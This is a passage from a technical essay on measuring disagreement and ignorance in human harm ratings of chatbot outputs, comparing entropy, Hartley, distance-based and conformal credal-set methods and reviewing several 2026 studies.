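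Vasilakes and colleagues knew of no real dataset that recorded disagreement, confidence and reliability together, so they simulated one with ten raters per item. Their encodings recovered the true label distributions better than majority votes or soft labels did. But the simulation used each rater's confidence and reliability to set how far their label strayed from the true distribution. Confidence may be a much poorer guide in harm ratings, where people on both sides of a dispute can be completely sure.

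### What a rating form would have to ask

Raters can use an undefined "unsure" button to mean either that both labels are reasonable or that they can't tell yet, so a form has to ask about the two separately. A simple form could offer four answers: "only 'safe' is reasonable", "only 'unsafe' is reasonable", "both are reasonable" and "I can't tell yet". Guerdan and colleagues similarly recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option, which raters must choose whenever they find both labels reasonable.

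If the developer also wants to know θ, the form needs a second question asking which label the rater would pick if they had to choose one. Together, the two answers show how raters choose when they find more than one label reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues caution that selecting every reasonable label may take raters more effort and so cost more, which is a reason to ask both questions for only some outputs.

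Developers who have to keep forced choice could instead randomly split the raters in half and tell one half to choose "unsafe" whenever that label seems reasonable, and the other half to choose it only when "safe" seems unreasonable. If raters follow these instructions, the difference between the shares of each half that choose "unsafe" estimates the share of people who accept both labels. For the second invented population, the shares would be about 0.7 and 0.3, a difference of 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.06 if each half had a hundred raters. However, raters who can't tell yet would still have to guess.

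Suppose the four-answer form shows that the 25% who were unsure about the first output consist of 15% who accept both labels and 10% who can't tell yet. At least 55% of people then accept "unsafe". The 10% might end up accepting "unsafe", "safe" or both, so the share who accept "unsafe" is between 55% and 65%. If those 10% are missing a fact, such as whether a mixture of chemicals is toxic, the developer can supply it and ask them again. Asking the other 15% again would not narrow the interval, because they have already given their answer.

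## Measuring the two components of a credal set

Suppose a developer has the right credal set for output A, the interval from 0.43 to 0.71 that the imprecise Dirichlet model gives for three "unsafe" votes out of five. To compare A with thousands of other outputs, the developer wants two numbers, one for how much people disagree and one for how little we know. But a credal set has no unique measure of uncertainty, as *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out, and different summaries capture different aspects of that uncertainty. The measures researchers have proposed give quite different values for output A.

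### Entropy and the Hartley measure

The usual measure of randomness in a single distribution is Shannon entropy. With two labels, it is

S(θ) = −θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ).

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone gives the same label and 1 when the population splits evenly. It is still 0.97 when θ = 0.6. A credal set's upper entropy is the highest entropy of any member, and its lower entropy is the lowest. A's interval contains 0.5, so its upper entropy is 1 bit. Its lower entropy is 0.86 bits, at 0.71, the endpoint farther from 0.5.

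The Hartley measure, which dates from 1928, applies to a list of possible answers without probabilities. It is the logarithm of the number of answers, so two possible labels give 1 bit. Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, extended it to credal sets. Their generalised Hartley measure first converts the set's lower probabilities into masses on sets of labels, much like the shares of raters in Dempster's method. For A, the lower probability of "unsafe" is 3/7 and that of "safe" is 2/7, which leaves 2/7 for the pair "safe or unsafe". The measure then multiplies each mass by the logarithm of the number of labels it covers:

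GH = 3/7 × log₂ 1 + 2/7 × log₂ 1 + 2/7 × log₂ 2 = 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

With two labels, the result always equals the width of the interval. With three, it also depends on how many labels remain open. In the earlier example, a hundred raters judged how harmful an output was. Thirty left two labels open and ten left all three open, so the result is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.46 bits. Complete ignorance about three labels would give 1.58 bits.

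Researchers usually judge measures of uncertainty by a list of axioms. A measure of total uncertainty should have a fixed maximum, reached under complete ignorance, and should change continuously with the credal set. It should never fall when the set grows, a property called monotonicity, and it should equal Shannon entropy when the set contains only one distribution. The uncertainty about two outputs together should be at most the sum of their separate uncertainties, and equal to the sum if the outputs are independent.

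Upper entropy satisfies all of these axioms. The generalised Hartley measure differs from Shannon entropy because it is zero for any single distribution, as a measure of ignorance should be. Lower entropy is not monotone, since widening A's interval to [0.43, 0.90] would reduce its lower entropy from 0.86 to 0.47.

### Two ways to split one bit

The older literature calls aleatoric uncertainty "conflict" and epistemic uncertainty "non-specificity", as *probly* (2026) notes, and tries to add them up to a total. Nobody found a measure of conflict for credal sets that satisfied the axioms. Researchers therefore took upper entropy as the total, measured one of the two parts, and obtained the other by subtraction. They did this in two ways:

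- The Hartley split uses the generalised Hartley measure for epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is upper entropy minus that measure.
- The entropy split uses lower entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is upper entropy minus lower entropy.

The table gives both, in bits, for the three outputs and for two extreme cases. Rounding explains the small discrepancy in C's row.

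| Output | Interval for θ | Total | Hartley split (aleatoric + epistemic) | Entropy split (aleatoric + epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.43, 0.71] | 1 | 0.71 + 0.29 | 0.86 + 0.14 |
| B | [0.59, 0.61] | 0.98 | 0.96 + 0.02 | 0.97 + 0.01 |
| C | [0.71, 1] | 0.86 | 0.58 + 0.29 | 0 + 0.86 |
| Known even split | 0.5 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 |
| Complete ignorance | [0, 1] | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 |

For output A, the Hartley split gives twice as much epistemic uncertainty as the entropy split. Its aleatoric part, found by subtraction, is 0.71. This is too low for any population that the interval allows, because every θ between 0.43 and 0.71 has an entropy of at least 0.86.

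The entropy split gives output C six times as much epistemic uncertainty as output A, although both have five votes and intervals of the same width. This happens because the entropy curve is flat near 0.5 and steep near 0 and 1. Hüllermeier and colleagues find the result counter-intuitive, because someone who has to predict a label should worry more about an interval around 0.5 than about one of the same width near 0 or 1. Still, the number is a sensible measure of how unsure we are about the amount of disagreement, as opposed to how unsure we are about θ, since C could be anything from unanimous to fairly divided.

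### The case of complete ignorance

Upper entropy is 1 bit for every interval that contains 0.5, so it is the same for a known even split and for complete ignorance. Evidence that narrows the interval does not change this total as long as the interval still contains 0.5.

Suppose a population is evenly divided over an output and the votes also come in evenly. The Hartley split gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0 before any votes, 0.5 after two votes, 0.8 after eight and 0.98 after 98. Because the total stays at 1 while the epistemic part shrinks, the aleatoric part has to rise with every pair of votes, even though it is supposed to be irreducible and nobody in the population has changed their mind.

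Hüllermeier and colleagues use the case of complete ignorance to argue against additive splits in general. When we know nothing, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two maximums are equal, aleatoric uncertainty, which is the difference between them, must be 0. But a developer who knows nothing about an output has no reason to believe that people would agree about it.

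They also say that the two parts may not be quantities that can be added. The generalised Hartley measure describes imprecision in our knowledge of a distribution, whereas entropy describes randomness in the labels drawn from it. The information theorist George Klir defended adding them, arguing that only the total needs to satisfy the axioms, provided that the parts complement each other. This answers the complaint about axioms, but it doesn't explain what the zero means.

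The zero makes sense as a lower bound, because a developer who knows nothing cannot rule out a unanimous population. Hüllermeier and colleagues therefore suggest reporting aleatoric uncertainty as the range from lower to upper entropy. The range is 0.86 to 1 for output A, 0 to 0.86 for C, and 0 to 1 under complete ignorance. If the population is known to be evenly split, the range is the single value 1. Lower entropy's lack of monotonicity is then not a defect, because a lower bound should fall when the set grows.

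### Distances from certainty

Entropy is hard to interpret for anyone who doesn't work with it. González-García and colleagues use distances instead. They measure from the corners of the simplex, where everyone gives the same label. They mainly use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. With two labels, it is the absolute difference between two values of θ.

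They define the three quantities separately:

- Total uncertainty is the distance from a corner to the farthest member of the set, for whichever corner makes this distance smallest.
- The aleatoric uncertainty of one distribution is its distance to the nearest corner. A credal set has a range of such values, one for each member.
- Epistemic uncertainty is half the largest distance between two members.

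For harm ratings, the aleatoric value is the share of the population that would not give the most common label (the dissenting share). If 60% of people would say "unsafe", the dissenting share is 0.4.

For an interval [a, b], total uncertainty is the smaller of 1 − a and b, the lowest dissenting share is the smaller of a and 1 − b, and epistemic uncertainty is (b − a)/2. For output A, the member farthest from θ = 1 is 0.43, at a distance of 0.57, and the member farthest from θ = 0 is 0.71, at a distance of 0.71. Total uncertainty is the smaller distance, 0.57.

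| Output | Total | Aleatoric range | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 0.29 to 0.50 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.41 | 0.39 to 0.41 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.29 | 0 to 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Known even split | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Complete ignorance | 1 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |

These measures avoid the main failures of the entropy-based ones. Complete ignorance has higher total uncertainty than a known even split. A and C have the same epistemic uncertainty, and complete ignorance leaves the dissenting share undetermined instead of setting it to zero.

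With two labels, the total still equals the lowest dissenting share plus twice the epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and colleagues had proposed this additive measure in 2022, despite their doubts about splitting uncertainty, with the whole width of the interval as the epistemic part. They derived it from axioms, one of which requires that moving an interval towards 0.5 by some amount adds as much uncertainty as extending it by the same amount at both ends. This axiom fixes how much weight disagreement gets relative to ignorance, and I see no fact about harm ratings that would settle what that weight should be.

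González-García and colleagues give up additivity because a component obtained by subtraction has no meaning of its own. With more than two labels, the lowest aleatoric value plus twice the epistemic uncertainty often does not equal the total anyway. In Ellsberg's urn, where only the share of red marbles, 1/3, is known, the total uncertainty is 2/3. The lowest aleatoric value is 1/3, which occurs when all the other marbles are the same colour, and the epistemic uncertainty is also 1/3. The sum is therefore 1, which is more than the total.

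### Regret

Another approach, from *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2024), defines epistemic uncertainty as the largest expected extra loss from forecasting with one member of the credal set when another member is true. The paper also uses a range for aleatoric uncertainty, from the lowest to the highest loss that would remain if the forecaster knew the true distribution.

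The result depends heavily on the loss, and so on what the forecast is for. Under squared error, A and C both have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.16. Under logarithmic loss, A's is 0.26 bits and C's is infinite, because C's interval includes θ = 1, and a forecaster who rules out "safe" has an infinite loss if someone says "safe". If the loss counts only wrong labels, A's is 0.43 and C's is 0, since "unsafe" is the better guess for every θ in C's interval.

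### More than two labels

With two labels, the size of a credal set is its length. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure* (Sale, Caprio and Hüllermeier, 2023) shows that extending this measure to area for three labels and volume for more is misleading. When a triangle of distributions flattens into a line, its area shrinks to zero, although the distributions at the two ends of the line may still be far apart. The credal set for Ellsberg's urn is such a line. So is the credal set for a harm rating if we know exactly what share of people would answer "unsure" but not how the others would divide between "safe" and "unsafe".

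Measuring lines by their length and other sets by their area violates monotonicity, because a thin triangle's area can be smaller than the length of a line inside it. Abellán and Moral tried volume in 1999 and rejected it for similar reasons.

Volume is also very sensitive to where the set's boundary lies. Sale and colleagues prove that as the number of labels grows, most of a set's volume comes to lie near its boundary. The boundary often depends on a fairly arbitrary choice, such as the setting *s* in the imprecise Dirichlet model. With five votes, raising *s* from 1 to 2 makes the interval for two labels 1.7 times as wide, but it multiplies the volume on a five-point scale of harm by more than eight. The generalised Hartley measure and the distance-based measure grow by a factor of 1.7 in both cases.

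The Hartley measure is hard to compute when there are many labels, because it requires a sum over every possible set of labels. Three labels have seven non-empty sets, but 26 labels have about 67 million. The distance-based epistemic measure needs only the distances between the distributions that generate the credal set. When the distance is total variation, the measure equals half the widest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event. This links it to maximum mean imprecision, a measure from *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025).

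Total variation ignores the order of the labels. A population split evenly between "harmless" and "mild" has the same dissenting share, 0.5, as one split evenly between "harmless" and "severe", although the second disagreement is surely more serious. For ordered labels, González-García and colleagues suggest the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability has to move along the scale. If neighbouring labels are one step apart, the two populations have aleatoric values of 0.5 and 1. The developer has to decide how far apart the labels are.

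### Tests on classifiers

The true uncertainty of a prediction is unknown, so researchers test these measures indirectly. In the most common test, a classifier doesn't classify the cases with the highest measured uncertainty, and researchers check whether its accuracy improves on the rest. Hüllermeier and colleagues ran this test on nine well-known datasets with random forests, each combining the predictions of a hundred decision trees. They averaged the results over a hundred random divisions into training and test data. Most measures worked well, except the aleatoric part of the Hartley split and the epistemic part of the entropy split, the two obtained by subtraction.

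González-García and colleagues found the same pattern on 59 datasets with at most ten classes, using credal sets generated by ten random forests. The table shows the average area under the curve of accuracy against the share of refused cases, in per cent, where higher is better.

| Component | Hartley split | Entropy split | Distance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 83.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| Epistemic | 87.1 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
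| Total | 88.4 | 88.4 | 88.6 |

The distance-based measures matched or nearly matched the best of the other measures. The epistemic measure took 0.004 seconds per dataset, compared with about nine seconds for the alternatives. On five datasets with more classes, it scored 89.8, compared with 84.5 for the entropy difference. It was also competitive on two standard datasets of small images.

This is good evidence against the subtracted parts, but not much evidence about whether the remaining measures separate disagreement from ignorance. A classifier makes mistakes for both reasons, so both kinds of measure can predict mistakes. In the table, the aleatoric measures do slightly better than the epistemic ones. None of these tests compared an aleatoric value with how much people disagreed about a case.

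A test designed for epistemic uncertainty produces a different ranking. Hofman and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of food and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had never seen. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the entropy difference scored 0.68, the generalised Hartley measure 0.48 and regret under logarithmic loss 0.70. The entropy difference therefore did clearly better than the Hartley measure, although it was the worst epistemic measure at predicting mistakes. When the classifiers were trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, the two measures scored almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.82.

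The distance-based measures also have a weakness, because they depend on the most extreme members of the set. González-García and colleagues added to their ensemble a model that always predicted the same class with certainty. Accuracy then fell as the classifier refused more cases, and the effect was larger for the distance-based measures than for the older ones.

This could happen with guardrail models. Suppose one model in an ensemble classifies every output as unsafe (θ = 1). For a harmless output, where the other models put θ between 0.05 and 0.10, the interval becomes [0.05, 1] and total uncertainty jumps from 0.10 to 0.95. For a disputed output, the interval widens from [0.45, 0.55] to [0.45, 1], but total uncertainty stays at 0.55. The harmless output now looks much more uncertain than the disputed one. González-García and colleagues attribute the problem to the credal set, not the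 measure. That is fair, but a developer will not always know that one of the models is broken.

### What to report for a harm rating

Irreducible disagreement makes up 71% of A's uncertainty under the Hartley split, 86% under the entropy split and 50% under the additive measure for two labels. All three figures come from the same interval, so a developer should not report any of them as a fact about the output.

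The width of the interval and the range of the dissenting share are safer measures. For A, the width is 0.29 and the dissenting share is between 29% and 50%. For B, the width is 0.02 and the dissenting share is between 39% and 41%. With two labels, both measures follow from the interval for θ, so reporting the interval is enough. With more labels, a developer can report the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event, and the range of the dissenting share.

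B has the higher minimum and A has the higher maximum, so the ranges alone don't determine which output is more disputed. González-García and colleagues rank cases by the minimum and use the maximum only to break ties, which would put B first. This ranking suits a developer who wants outputs that are certainly disputed, perhaps to discuss the policy behind them.

These ranges are only as reliable as the intervals they are computed from, and intervals from the imprecise Dirichlet model often exclude θ. Relative likelihood intervals would put the dissenting share between 8% and 50% for A, 31% and 50% for B, and 0% and 32% for C. After A's five votes, which split three to two, the population could still be close to consensus or evenly divided.

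A developer should also report what causes the width, since none of the measures here distinguishes between too few votes, people who never rate, and an unknown mix of groups.

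## Predicting credal sets for outputs that few people have rated

All the intervals so far are calculated from votes on the output itself. A widely used chatbot writes far more replies than a developer can pay people to rate, so for most outputs a model has to predict the credal set from the text alone. The model learns from the outputs that people have rated, and what it can learn about disagreement and ignorance depends on how many people rated each one.

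### What one label per output cannot teach

Most training data have one label per item. Some models learn from such data to predict a distribution over possible values of θ, whose spread is meant to represent epistemic uncertainty. Javanmardi and colleagues cite proofs by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022, 2023) that a model cannot learn this spread without bias unless its designers make strong assumptions about it in advance.

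Suppose a developer collects one label for each of a large number of outputs that the model cannot tell apart. Every output might have θ = 0.6, or 60% of them might have θ = 1 and the rest θ = 0. In both cases, about 60% of the labels will be "unsafe", however many outputs the developer adds. In the first case we could know θ exactly for every output, and in the second we could know only that it is 0 or 1. Since the labels look the same in both cases, any spread that the model reports for θ must come from its assumptions.

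Two labels per output, from different raters, would distinguish the two cases, because the raters would agree on 52% of the outputs in the first case and on all of them in the second. A few hundred outputs with two ratings each therefore contain information that a million with one rating each do not.

Javanmardi and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether the same problem affects models that predict credal sets. Their method avoids it by requiring several ratings for at least some items.

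### Adding a margin to a predicted share

The method adapts conformal prediction, a general technique that uses a model's errors on held-out data to put a margin around its new predictions. For harm ratings with two labels, it works like this:

1. Divide the outputs that many people have rated into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a model on the training set to predict an output's unsafe share from its text.
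3. For each calibration output, measure the distance between the predicted share and the share among its raters.
4. Sort these distances and pick a cut-off, *q*. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration outputs, *q* is the 90th smallest distance.
5. For a new output, return every θ within *q* of the predicted share.

If *q* is 0.15 and the model predicts 0.6, the credal set is [0.45, 0.75]. With *n* calibration outputs and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the distance with rank (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With more than two labels, the developer uses a distance between distributions, such as total variation, and the credal set is a region of the probability simplex.

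Javanmardi and colleagues show that the set then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any model, however poor, as long as the calibration outputs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from the same source are exchangeable. The new output's distance is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 others, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. A poor model makes larger errors, which increase *q* and widen the sets. With fewer than nine calibration outputs, even the largest distance is not enough to guarantee 90% coverage, so the method has to return the vacuous set.

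Only the calibration outputs need many ratings. The predictor can be trained on ordinary single labels, or in any other way that produces shares. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, for example, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a language model to state a confidence that matches the share of raters who chose a label. One of their datasets contains 9,649 texts, each rated offensive or not by five people. The model's confidence is a single number, which cannot separate disagreement from ignorance. Adding a conformal margin would turn the number into an interval, but would not by itself separate the two.

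### The same margin for every output

Because *q* is the same for all outputs, two outputs with the same predicted share get the same credal set, even if one resembles thousands in the training set and the other resembles none.

The width varies only when the set is cut off at 0 or 1. With *q* = 0.15, a prediction of 0.95 gives [0.80, 1], with a width of 0.20, while a prediction of 0.6 gives a width of 0.30. The entropy split reverses the order, assigning 0.72 bits of epistemic uncertainty to the first output and 0.19 to the second. Javanmardi and colleagues noticed this effect in their results, where low epistemic uncertainty occurred only with high aleatoric uncertainty. Neither ordering reflects how much data the model had to learn from.

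They suggest dividing each distance by the entropy of the predicted distribution plus a small constant, so that the margin grows when the model predicts more disagreement. This made sense for their data, where errors varied more when the predicted entropy was higher. But it also makes the width depend on predicted disagreement by construction. With their constant of 0.1, the margin around a prediction of 0.6 is almost 2.8 times as large as the margin around 0.95.

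Another version of the method allows two outputs with the same predicted share to have credal sets of different widths. The model predicts a beta distribution over θ for each output (a Dirichlet distribution if there are more than two labels), and the credal set contains every θ whose density is at least a certain fraction of the maximum. The model is in effect predicting votes, since a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 3 gives the same set as three "unsafe" votes out of five under the relative likelihood rule. One with parameters 61 and 41 gives the same set as sixty out of a hundred. Here, though, the calibration data determine the threshold. This version can represent knowing more about one output than about another, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure that it does so correctly.

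Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, build the set differently. They score each label using the model's prediction, then score each distribution over labels by the weighted average of these scores. They prove that the distributions scoring above a cut-off form a closed convex set, and they say that one benefit of the method is that it separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

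This set is poorly suited to a developer who wants to find disputed outputs. A weighted average is highest when all the weight is on one label, so unless the set is empty, it always includes a distribution in which everybody agrees. With two labels, the range for one label's probability can be [0.4, 1] or [0, 0.7] but never [0.5, 0.7]. The lowest dissenting share the set allows is therefore always zero, even if the model has learned from thousands of similar outputs that people are divided. One of the scores that Javanmardi and colleagues tested has the same form, and they report that its sets tended to include the corners of the simplex and were sometimes empty.

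### Calibration outputs with few raters

For the calibration outputs, we know the share among the people who rated them but not the true share, so the guarantee applies to the share that a similar panel would produce for the new output. Caprio and colleagues state that, with a finite number of raters, their guarantee refers to the aggregated ratings and assumes that the same raters judge the calibration items and the new one.

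Javanmardi and colleagues give a theorem for the true distribution. It requires a tolerance ε and a small probability δ such that, for every output, using the raters' share instead of the true share changes the distance by less than ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The developer then does two things:

- calibrate with the stricter error rate (α − δ)/(1 − δ) instead of α;
- add ε to the resulting cut-off.

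The enlarged set contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 1 − α. The proof multiplies the probability that the raters' share falls inside the original set, (1 − α)/(1 − δ), by the probability that this share is accurate enough, 1 − δ. (Strictly, this assumes that inaccurate panels are no more common when their share falls inside the set. Without that assumption, the guarantee in the next example would be 89.7% instead of 90%.)

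Suppose the developer wants 90% coverage and sets δ to 0.05. If 100 random raters judged each calibration output, ε must be slightly above 0.10. The stricter error rate is 5.3%, so with 99 calibration outputs the cut-off is now the 95th smallest distance. If that distance is 0.18, the margin is about 0.28, and a prediction of 0.6 gives [0.32, 0.88]. With five raters per output, ε must exceed 0.5, because five random raters from an evenly divided population all agree about 6% of the time. The set is then vacuous for almost any prediction.

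The correction may be unnecessary in practice, since sampling error in the calibration shares already tends to increase *q*. But this means that disagreement among raters can widen the set even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose θ is 0.6 for every output and the model always predicts exactly 0.6. With 90% coverage and a large calibration set, the credal set for a new output depends on how many people rated each of the others:

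| Raters per calibration output | Cut-off *q* | Credal set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | [0, 1] |
| 5 | 0.40 | [0.20, 1] |
| 100 | 0.08 | [0.52, 0.68] |

With one rater per output, the observed share is always 0 or 1, so the method counts any disagreement among raters as model error. If everyone agreed about every output and the model predicted this correctly, *q* would be 0 with any number of raters.

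### Results on text, photographs and simulated data

Javanmardi and colleagues tested the method on ChaosNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which raters judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair is a description of a woman in a bar drinking from a glass, followed by the claim that the drink is water. The dataset's creators chose pairs on which an earlier panel of five people had disagreed, and had 100 new people rate each one. Javanmardi and colleagues used 3,113 pairs, with 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

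Average coverage met or exceeded the targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, but the sets were often large. At the 80% target, the sets based on total variation contained between 24% and 33% of all possible distributions in three examples. The sets from the version that predicts a Dirichlet distribution contained 6%, 47% and 8% for the same examples, so they varied much more in size between items. Coverage here means that a set contains the shares among the 100 raters, which are close but not identical to the population's shares.

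CIFAR-10H contains 10,000 small photographs, and an average of 51 people sorted each one into one of ten categories. The researchers used an existing classifier trained with only one label per image, and reserved the share of people who chose each category for calibration and testing. In one example, the classifier strongly favoured "cat" while people were about evenly divided between "cat" and "dog". The researchers count this as a success because the measured epistemic uncertainty was fairly high. But the version they used computes the set from the predicted distribution alone, so an image that everyone recognised as a cat would have received the same set and the same epistemic uncertainty if the classifier had made the same prediction for it.

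Simulated data allow a stricter test, because the true distributions are known. Javanmardi and colleagues generated 1,500 items for each of several tasks with three to ten classes, and estimated each item's distribution from 1, 5, 10 or 100 simulated labels. With a 90% target, the sets covered the true distribution often enough in almost all settings, even with one label per item. But the sets could again be large. In an example with three classes and a 95% target, the total variation set contained every possible distribution with one label per item, 46% of them with five labels, 64% with ten and 6% with a hundred.

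In another simulation, the sets became much smaller when the training data grew from 10 to 1,000 items and the calibration data stayed the same. Their average size therefore depends on how much the model has learned, as epistemic uncertainty should. It is much less certain that a wide set for a particular output means we know little about that output.

### Unusual and adversarial prompts

The coverage guarantee holds only on average over outputs. Suppose that 5% of the calibration outputs are replies to adversarial prompts, and that the sets contain the true share for 93% of ordinary outputs but only 33% of these replies. Average coverage is 90%, which meets the guarantee, but the sets miss the true share for most of the replies to adversarial prompts, which are the outputs a safety team cares about most.

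The average coverage also applies only to the population that the calibration outputs came from. If users discover a new way to provoke the chatbot and adversarial prompts rise to half of all prompts, coverage in this example falls to 63%. The calibration data can also become unrepresentative if the chatbot is updated, the language or safety policy changes, or new raters judge differently from the earlier ones. Exchangeability is especially doubtful when people attack a guardrail model, because they look for inputs on which its predictions are wrong. All the conversations in DICES-350 are adversarial, so a margin calibrated on them has no guarantee for everyday use.

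A developer can calibrate separately for each known kind of prompt, and the coverage guarantee then holds within each kind. For 90% coverage, this requires at least nine rated outputs per kind, and with exactly nine, the margin is the largest of their errors. Separate calibration does not help with attacks that nobody has anticipated. With a fixed margin, the credal set for an output from such an attack is no wider than the others, so a developer cannot tell from its width that the prediction may be unreliable.

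### Separate outputs for the two uncertainties

Several papers from 2026 report that their models separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Two of them add an output specifically for aleatoric uncertainty. Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, explain why this might be necessary. They cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the two measured uncertainties had a correlation of at least 0.78, and a proof by Tomov and colleagues that different combinations of disagreement and ignorance can lead to the same best prediction. In such a case, no formula applied to that prediction can recover which combination produced it. (The correlations here and below are rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the cases in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.)

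*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* introduces CREDENCE, a model that first predicts attributes people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then uses them to predict the overall label. Five small networks each estimate the probability of every attribute, and the lowest and highest estimates bound the credal set. The variance of the five estimates measures epistemic uncertainty. A separate network, trained on raters' disagreement, estimates aleatoric uncertainty.

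On restaurant reviews, CREDENCE's aleatoric output correlated at 0.785 with the researchers' measure of disagreement. The best of the other methods reached 0.356, as did CREDENCE without its aleatoric network. Training that network without disagreement labels gave 0.523, so most of the advantage comes from training on the same measure used in the test. It is still useful to know that a model can predict this measure fairly well from the text of a review.

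The measure is the share of raters who answered "unknown" because they could not tell, for example, how noisy the restaurant was. This is not quite disagreement, because raters who all answer "unknown" agree with each other. About three quarters of the answers about noise were "unknown", and a network can predict this answer by recognising that a review never mentions noise. The best correlation was 0.463 on a dataset of hate speech, which is closer to harm ratings, and 0.198 on a dataset of emotions in online comments.

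Mukherjee and colleagues, whose team overlaps with CREDENCE's, use one network with separate branches. The aleatoric branch learns to predict the entropy of the raters' labels. Another branch learns to predict the model's errors and controls the size of the credal set. Neither branch's training signal affects the other. The aleatoric branch's predictions had a correlation with the raters' entropy of 0.74 on restaurant reviews, 0.68 on hate speech and 0.68 on emotions. The researchers concede that high correlations are expected, since they trained the branch to predict this entropy.

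They put more weight on two question-answering datasets, where the correlations were 0.45 and 0.42. The ambiguity measure for these datasets comes from how often possible answers occur in a body of text, not from raters. But the paper is inconsistent about whether this measure was also the training target, so it is unclear how independent the test is.

The correlation between the two uncertainties was only 0.05 to 0.08 on all five datasets, but the training objective penalized correlation. Without the penalty, the correlation on restaurant reviews rose to between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below that of standard methods. In one series of these runs, however, the aleatoric branch's correlation with raters' entropy was only about 0.36, about half the figure in the main results. A low correlation between the two uncertainties is also not always desirable. If the outputs that divide people are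 also rare in the training data, both uncertainties rise together, and an accurate measure should reflect that.

The epistemic branch is trained to predict the model's error against a single majority label, so it partly learns to predict disagreement among raters. Even a perfect model has larger errors on disputed outputs. If it correctly predicts that a share of 0.6 of raters would call an output unsafe, and the majority label is "unsafe", its error is 0.4, even though the prediction can't be improved. If it correctly predicts a share of 0.95, its error is only 0.05.

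Both papers also depart from the standard reading by representing aleatoric uncertainty with a value outside the credal set. Their models use the set only for epistemic uncertainty, so even complete success would not show that a credal set can represent both kinds of uncertainty.

### Emotions in faces and comments

The next two studies test the same split on judgements about which people disagree, though without using credal sets. For *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained five neural networks to recognise emotions in photographs of faces. Ten people had labelled each face, but the networks learned only from the majority labels. The average entropy of the five predictions measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the extra entropy from differences between the networks measures epistemic uncertainty.

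The researchers compared each component of uncertainty with something outside the model. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise with disagreement between raters, and epistemic uncertainty should rise when the researchers blur, cover or otherwise corrupt the images. The table gives rank correlations between aleatoric uncertainty and rater disagreement, and scores for detecting corrupted images by their epistemic uncertainty, where guessing scores 0.5.

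| Component | Correlation with disagreement | Detection of corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.657 | 0.587 |
| Epistemic | 0.586 | 0.599 |

Each component does slightly better at its own task, and the difference for disagreement is larger than chance would explain, but the two are nearly interchangeable. Compared with CREDENCE's 0.785, this result is stronger evidence that a measure can track disagreement without being trained on it, but weaker evidence that the two components are separate.

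Inoshita and Ueno's practical test was less encouraging. They wanted a system that rejects corrupted images but keeps clear photographs of ambiguous faces. A threshold on epistemic uncertainty that rejected 70% of the corrupted images also rejected 82% of the ambiguous faces. Using a single network's confidence was worse, rejecting 90% of the ambiguous faces.

Epistemic uncertainty also hardly changed for faces from a different dataset, with a detection score of 0.538. The researchers see this as a good sign because the new faces were similar to the old ones, but the networks' accuracy fell from 86% on the original test set to about 71% on the new faces. Epistemic uncertainty should show developers a drop of this size.

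In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026), Inoshita and Ueno used online comments that three to five people had labelled from a list of 28 emotions. They kept a language model fixed and trained a final layer to predict the share of raters who chose each emotion. They sampled thirty plausible settings for this layer, rather than finding a single best one, and computed the two uncertainties from the resulting predictions.

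The correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement, calculated across emotions rather than comments, was 0.489 on the validation data and 0.336 on the test data. With only 23 or 24 emotions, these figures are very imprecise, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.10 to 0.78. Training on majority labels gave slightly higher correlations, 0.556 and 0.417, so the link does not depend on training with the raters' shares. Even a perfect correlation would show only which emotions people tend to dispute, so it would not help a developer find the disputed comments.

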